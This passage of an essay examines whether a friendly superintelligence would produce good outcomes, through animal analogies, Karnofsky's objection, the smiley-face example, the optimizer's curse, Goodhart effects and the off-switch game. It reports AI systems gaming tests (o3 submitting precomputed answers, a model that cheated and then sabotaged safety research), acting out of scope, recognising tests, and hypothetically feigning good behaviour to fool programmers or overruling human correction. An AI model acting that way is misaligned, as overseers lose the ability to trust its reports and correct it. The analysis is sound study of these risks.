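Vinge also reports a rule from the mathematician I. J. Good, which he paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He calls the idea wonderful, but says most of his friends don't believe it because it is so hard to say what the stronger party gains. Another commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that an agent that can't rule out meeting something stronger might spare weaker ones in the hope of similar treatment. But it has this reason only if the stronger agent is likely to know and care how it behaved. Humanity's treatment of chickens violates Good's rule, so it would not help persuade a superintelligence to treat humans well.

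### Nobody designed humans to be kind to chickens

The obvious reply is that humans in these cases were powerful but not friendly. Evolution didn't shape humans to look after chickens or gorillas, and neither species had any say in what humans would want. People will have a say in what an AI wants, at least at the start, because "we get to make the first move", as Bostrom puts it. On this view, factory farming is evidence about what happens if developers fail to make an AI friendly, and doesn't count against the claim that a friendly AI would produce good outcomes.

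Battery hens did not design humans, which is a good reason to think their treatment is irrelevant to how an AGI designed by humans would treat us. But the same reasoning makes the good treatment of pet dogs and babies irrelevant, because dogs did not design their owners and babies did not design their mothers. Parents evolved strong feelings for their children because children who received care were more likely to survive and have children of their own.

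Someone who wants to keep the spaniel as an example can instead choose cases by motive. The claim assumes that the system cares about people, so the relevant cases are those in which the more capable party cared about the less capable one, however that came about. This criterion seems fair, and it includes parents and devoted owners but excludes the poacher.

People who care can still cause harm. The advice to lay babies on their fronts was a factual mistake, like the guardian's bad investment. The pug is different, because breeders and buyers can know that a flat face makes breathing harder and still prefer it. Cases of real affection therefore give some reason to expect good results, but they also show that affection mixed with other tastes can do harm.

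The analogy with factory farming also still partly applies. Most people who buy cheap chicken feel no hostility towards chickens, and many would be upset to see one mistreated. They care a little, but they care more about the price. An AI could be friendly in this weak sense, wishing people well whenever that didn't conflict with something it wanted more. Anyone who relies on the reply has to use "friendly" to mean a stronger concern than most shoppers have for chickens.

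### What a less able party can know in advance

The analogies do show that the less able party is bad at describing what could be done for it. The dog had no idea of the benefit, while the mother in 1800 knew what the benefit would be but had no means of getting it. People today are probably in the mother's position on disease, but may be closer to the dog's on what minds very different from ours might enjoy. In either case, being unable to imagine how something could be done is weak evidence that nobody could do it.

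Animals also cannot foresee the harms humans may do to them. The wild ancestors of the chicken could no more have foreseen a broiler shed than a dog can foresee a vaccine. If a large gap in ability makes the results hard to imagine, they may be unimaginably bad as easily as unimaginably good. Whether the animals were helped or harmed depended on what humans wanted, and the size of the gap only made the effect larger.

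The analogies also don't show that anyone will judge the results by the recipient's own standard. People may want only part of what someone more capable could give them. In the comments on *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky asked a reader what he would do with a complete walkthrough of the rest of his life, like the guides players use when they get stuck in a video game. The reader said he would use it to get out of his current money troubles and then lock it in a bank, because looking up winning lottery numbers would be cheating, though he might still search it for a cure for cancer.

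Unlike a dog or a baby, people can set terms like these before a superintelligence exists. A closer human comparison may be a woman in the early stages of dementia who writes down how she wants her family to look after her. They love her and will soon understand far more than she does. Ten years later a doctor offers a treatment that didn't exist when she wrote the instructions, and her family has to work out what she would have said.

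## How errors in the system's goal change the result

The argument's goal premise is that the system's actual aims match what is good. Its builders could have excellent reasons to believe this and still be wrong. How much their mistake matters depends on whether a slightly wrong goal leads to a slightly worse future or to a worthless one.

### A proof that a hundred experts have checked

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend donating to the institute, which is now called MIRI. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument, which the team believed was airtight, that its utility function was friendly. In his scenario, 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance that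 switching the system on would lead to an outcome about as bad as an unfriendly AI would cause at above 90 percent.

He admitted that he had no tight argument for that figure. He quoted a LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, who compared the problem to cryptography. After decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that contain mistakes, or that rely on a faulty definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought an error could be in any of several places:

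- The proof may be wrong.
- The formal definition of friendliness may fail to capture the programmers' values.
- The definition may capture their values exactly, and those values may be catastrophic in a way nobody anticipated.
- The goal may be fine, but the system's picture of the world may have a flaw that only shows up after it has changed a great deal.

Moderate doubts about each of these four make it unlikely that all of them are all right. If each independently has a 55 percent chance of being all right, the chance that all four are is 0.55⁴, or about 9 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 81 percent. So Karnofsky's figure depends heavily on how much confidence the 100 experts should give us. He thought they should give us little, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them.

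The figure also assumes that any one of these errors would be fatal. Karnofsky took this assumption from the institute's arguments, which implied that even a small error would probably lead to catastrophe. Someone who thinks a nearly right goal would produce a nearly right future has less reason to be pessimistic.

None of this refutes the claim that a friendly AI would produce good outcomes, because the system in Karnofsky's story is friendly only in the sense that its builders used a method they trusted. But like that team, people deciding whether to switch on a real system would have to act on experts' belief that it was friendly.

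### Replies to Karnofsky

One reply, in the LessWrong discussion *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, is that not trying to build a friendly AI would be even worse, because an unfriendly one would then be almost certain. A 10 percent chance of success is better than none. This argument is persuasive if somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway. If people can wait, they should compare the 10 percent with their chances of a good future without a superintelligence.

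Another commenter worried that an AI with an almost friendly goal might keep people alive in terrible conditions, which could be worse than the extinction that an AI indifferent to people might cause. A later comment suggested that the easiest way to build an evil AI is to try to build a friendly one and "get the sign of something wrong". A misplaced minus sign could make a system maximise what its designers wanted to minimise.

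Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction 0, and a near miss −10. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, a 2 percent chance of a near miss, and an 88 percent chance of extinction, its expected value is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The attempt is worse than certain extinction, even though success is five times as likely as a near miss. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but even a small chance of a near miss could outweigh a larger chance of success.

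Others pointed out that nobody had proposed to skip testing, and that weaker AI systems could first help people find mistakes in a proof. This would reduce the risk of a faulty proof, but it would help less with the last error on Karnofsky's list, which appears only once the system has changed the world.

Karnofsky suggested "tool AI", in which an AGI could recommend plans and leave people to carry them out, much as Google Maps compares routes and shows you the best one but leaves the driving to you. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

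Programmers could also make the patient's welfare one of the system's goals, but then it might lie to him whenever a lie led to a better result. Honest explanations could also be useless. For example, the full explanation of why Deep Blue moved a pawn is a tree of billions of possible positions.

Tool AI would still give people some of the feedback that Karnofsky wanted, since they could reject a plan before it was carried out. But they might also reject good plans they didn't understand. Developers have already gone beyond tools. OpenAI's Astra models, for example, can carry out long tasks by themselves.

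### An AI trained on smiling faces

A goal can look right during training and turn out to be wrong. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Builders would then make human happiness, as those machines recognised it, the basic emotional value of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

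Hibbard was indignant. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he replied, its recognition of expressions would be better than any human's, and molecular pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photos perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The photos with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. (The story may not be true. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a later book chapter, Yudkowsky says he couldn't find a first-hand report, but that such failures are a real concern.)

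Any set of examples fits many different rules. If the training photos show smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats, the rules "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both sort them correctly. The photos don't determine how to classify a molecular smiley face. People reject it at once because they know what they want the AI for, though the same people might say that the Mona Lisa, which is only paint, is smiling.

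A superintelligence could surely tell a molecule from a face, as Hibbard said, but Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect smile detector would not be enough. While an AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems well behaved. Once it is powerful, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. One reader added that the AI's main reason to behave well early on would be to fool its programmers, because the smiles it earned honestly would be trivial compared with the number it could manufacture later.

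In 2004 Hibbard argued that the tank story doesn't apply to reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in general. He also revised his proposal so that the system would learn what happiness is from people's expressions of agreement, and what it learned would then train its actions. The revision is an improvement because people could correct the system when it misjudged happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

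The warnings in Yudkowsky's chapter show why good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how a system will behave once it has far more power. The philosopher Colin Allen, commenting on the chapter, complained that these warnings were about as practical as telling an investor to buy low and sell high, which is a fair complaint from someone who wants to build a friendly AI.

### Understanding without caring

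A dangerous AI would probably know exactly what its builders had meant, but it would act on that knowledge only if it aimed to do what they meant. A common objection is that an AI stupid enough to confuse happiness with a paralysed smile would be too stupid to threaten anyone. That may be right, but an AI that understood its builders could still pursue a different goal.

Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, gives a human example. Sex evolved to be pleasurable because it led to children. People understand this but use contraception anyway.

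If programmers tell an early AI to adopt the right goal once it is clever enough to understand that goal, the AI has to interpret the instruction before it is clever enough. The programmers can give it signs by which to recognise the right goal, but if one sign is slightly off, the AI may choose the wrong goal. They also can't ask the finished superintelligence how to program the early version.

Current systems sometimes show the same gap between knowing what is wanted and doing it. In June 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated on programming tasks. In one task that asked for a faster program, it found the answer the scoring software had already calculated and submitted that. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. In the British tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra likewise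 sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. These models had narrow tasks and no plan to take over anything, but better understanding would not have fixed their behaviour.

### The optimizer's curse

Even a system with the right goal can misjudge how well each plan would serve it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if you estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if you have no general tendency to overestimate.

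The option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, because a high estimate can come from a good option or from an error in its favor, and picking the highest selects for both. For example, if every option is really worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of three options is overestimated by 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54.

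Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that, on average, you don't underestimate the option you pick. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. You therefore overestimate it by at least as much as you overestimate the truly best option, and that second amount is zero on average.

Usually some options really are better than others. Suppose a system considers ten plans, and both their true values and the errors in its estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the highest of the ten is on average:

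1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.18

Half of the variation in the estimates comes from real differences between the plans and half from errors. On average, the chosen plan is therefore worth only half its estimate, or about 1.09. The average would be 0 for a plan picked at random and 1.54 for a plan chosen by a system with no errors.

In this example, the system can correct its forecasts by halving every estimate. The ranking stays the same, so the system still picks the same plan. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes the problem here as an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision.

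Correcting for the optimizer's curse can change the decision if some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's introduction, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine have unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60, but each holds 45 coins. Someone who trusts the labels picks the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

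The disappointment also shrinks when the options' true values are further apart, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, and the same errors as before, a chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time. Smith and Winkler's paper put the average disappointment at 0.22, but their 2007 correction raised it to 0.54.

A superintelligence would presumably know about the curse and adjust for it. To do so, it needs a reasonable idea of how good plans tend to be and how large its errors are, and Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from. People face the same problem when they choose between building a friendly AI and other plans. If they choose the friendly AI because its estimated benefits are the highest, they should probably lower that estimate.

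### When a harder search makes things worse

In the ten-plan example, considering more plans still leads to a better result. Goodhart's law describes a worse case, in which a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people or machines optimise it. If a school judges teachers by exam results, the teachers may teach better at first and then start giving pupils the answers.

This effect appears if we change the example so that 1 plan in 1,000 is a loophole, which the system rates at 100 although it is really worth −50. The system picks a loophole whenever it finds one.

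| Plans considered | Highest estimate, no loopholes | True value, no loopholes | True value with loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | −3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −31 |

The system always overestimates how good its plan will be, but searching longer still improves the result if the goal has no loopholes. If the goal does have loopholes, the system that considers only ten plans does best because it will probably never find a loophole, and a more intelligent system would do worse.

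*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a system whose goal includes only some of the things people value, when all of those things use up limited resources. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, optimising that goal indefinitely makes the overall result arbitrarily bad.

Suppose a hospital has 100 units of money to spend. Its true value is the amount spent on treatment multiplied by the amount spent on cleaning, but its AI manager has been told only about treatment.

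| Treatment | Cleaning | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 95 | 5 | 475 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first the manager spends unused money and the hospital improves, so anyone judging the manager by its early results would be impressed. The manager then starts taking money from cleaning, and the hospital gets worse.

The result holds only if treatment and cleaning compete for the same money, the system keeps optimising, and losing the last of the cleaning does more harm than extra treatment can make up for. If the value were the sum of the two amounts, spending everything on treatment would be as good as any other way of spending the full 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either having the system leave unmentioned things as they are or letting people keep revising its goal. The first remedy would keep cleaning at 20 and give a value of 1,600,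 which is much better than 0 but less than the 2,500 from an even split.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. Asking people to judge millions of answers would have been too expensive, so a large AI model stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, then optimised a language model to get high scores from the imitators. The imitators' scores kept rising, while the original judge's score often rose and then fell. When the language model picked the best of several answers, the judge's score roughly followed this formula:

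R = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones, α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly those gains run out. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to 0 when *d* is 10. Larger imitators trained on more data delayed the fall. The experiment therefore partly supports both sides, since a better measure can withstand more optimisation but may still fail eventually.

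Later work suggests that the kind of error matters as much as its size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that if very large errors are rare enough, more optimisation can keep improving the true result. If they are more common, a system can get an enormous score without improving the true result. Very large errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models they examined, but they warned that this might not be true of future ones.

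In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tests in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating on the tests was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. Small differences in how people explain a task may therefore have large effects on what a model learns from it.

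### A system that can hedge and ask

A system that knows its goal could be wrong has a reason to be careful. For example, an AI managing a hospital might think there was a 10 percent chance that cleaning mattered, and so keep paying for it or ask whether it did. MIRI's 2001 proposal for an AI that treats its goals as uncertain was an early version of this idea.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows why a system that is unsure whether a plan is good for people can do better by letting them switch it off. Suppose the system thinks a plan has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it first asks someone who knows which is true and will stop a bad plan, the expected value is 8.

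People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, the value of asking becomes:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

Asking is still better if people are wrong less than a third of the time. But if the system is 99 percent sure that the plan is good, asking is worth it only if people are wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. A system that confident would overrule most people. That would be fine if its confidence were justified, but a system with a subtle error in its goal might be just as confident.

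Much of the original claim therefore holds if the system is uncertain about its goal. The goal doesn't have to be exactly right at the start, as long as the system seriously considers the right goal as a possibility and people's answers are good evidence about it. The first condition matters because a manager that had never considered cleaning wouldn't ask about it.

### What language models know about values

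Older arguments about friendly AI often emphasised how hard it would be to tell a machine what people value. Language models have made this look easier. GPT-4 could work out what a user meant from a badly worded request, and in 2023 this started a debate about the "value misspecification" argument, roughly the idea that specifying human values is a central obstacle. One side said GPT-4 showed substantial progress on that problem, and that earlier writers had underestimated how much a model could learn from ordinary text. The other side replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

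In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem of friendly AI is one of "communication", conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good". Language models seem to have made that easier. But he also argued that an AI with a perfect concept of a smile could still do something horrible with it.

Progress in AI systems' understanding of what people want probably matters most for limited tasks. A system asked to cure cancer must not count killing the patients as a cure, and an ordinary understanding of what people want is enough to rule that out. It may not be enough for a system that decides what the whole future should be like, because people disagree about that.

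Developers can also use what a model knows by having it judge another model's plans. The judge's approval is a much better goal for the second model than the number of smiles. But it is still a measure to optimise, like the imitators' scores in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, and a powerful enough system might find plans that the judge wrongly approves.

### Agar's case for expecting a solution

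Agar argues that AI research can continue before anyone has solved the problem of controlling a superintelligence. He distinguishes between unsolved problems that we can reasonably expect to solve and those that we can't. In 2016 he knew of no battery that could power a car for 600 kilometres, but engineers knew roughly how to improve batteries, so city planners could count on better ones. (Some electric cars have since gone well beyond that distance.) By contrast, we can't reasonably expect anyone to invent time travel soon, so there is no reason to build a cage for a live *Tyrannosaurus*.

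He puts the control problem in the same group as the batteries because he expects AI systems to become capable of acting in the world only gradually, and the first ones to be clumsy. If a floor-cleaning robot starts ramming people, its makers will notice and fix it. If a cancer-research system formed the goal of giving people cancer, it might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and people would notice. They would have many chances to correct such systems, much as parents correct children, and the systems could later keep each other in check.

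This directly answers Karnofsky, whose imagined team has only one chance. It also fits some later events. OpenAI found problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved it and released a successor. But Agar expected programmers to rewrite the faulty lines of code, and nobody can identify the lines that make a modern language model cheat. The successor also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes it harder to know whether a correction has worked.

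Mistakes may also become harder to spot as systems improve. In a 2011 conversation with Karnofsky, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quotes Bostrom's warning: "When dumb, smarter is safer… however, when smart, smarter is more dangerous." A floor-cleaning robot bumps into fewer people as it improves, but a system that lies also gets caught less often as it gets better at lying. Battery engineers don't have this problem because a battery can't deceive an inspector about how much charge it holds.

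Agar accepts that some risk of extinction would remain. He compares it to jogging, which slightly raises your risk of a heart attack that morning but is worth it for your health. The comparison works only if the risk from AI is low, and jogging, unlike AI, doesn't put other people's lives at risk. His argument gives a reason to think a friendly AI is more likely to exist, which helps people who want to act on the claim that such an AI would produce good outcomes, but it doesn't support that claim.

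### Humble superintelligence

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), Schwitzgebel proposes giving a superintelligence habits that would limit the damage if it were wrong. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence might well cause human extinction, but he doesn't think extinction is nearly certain. He thinks people might be able to design one that doubts its own judgement, takes small steps and waits to see the results, and seeks others' approval before it acts. He compares it to a philosophy professor who could out-argue any student about Kant but still accepts that the student might be right.

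An agent that follows ordinary expected-value reasoning may go ahead with a drastic plan it thinks is for the best, even if 99 other agents think the plan is a mistake. Suppose there are 100 superintelligences, each with an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that some irreversible plan is a good idea. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If each needed two others to agree before acting, the chance of a disaster would be about 8 percent.

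A humble system would be less likely to ruin the future because of a small error in its goal, since people and other systems could object before it had gone very far. In the loophole example, it would distrust a plan rated 100 when every other plan was rated below 5, but it would also sometimes hold back from a plan that really was that good. Humility makes it more plausible that the results would be at least decent, but less plausible that they would be far better than anything people could have planned.

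Its builders would also have to get the humility right. Schwitzgebel mentions Daoism as one model, and imagines a superintelligence that values people as a nature lover values wild animals and mostly leaves them alone. He was inclined to agree with a reader, Jared Harris, who worried that it might come to preserve people's "natural beauty" against their wishes, or manipulate them so subtly that they thought they had made every decision themselves.
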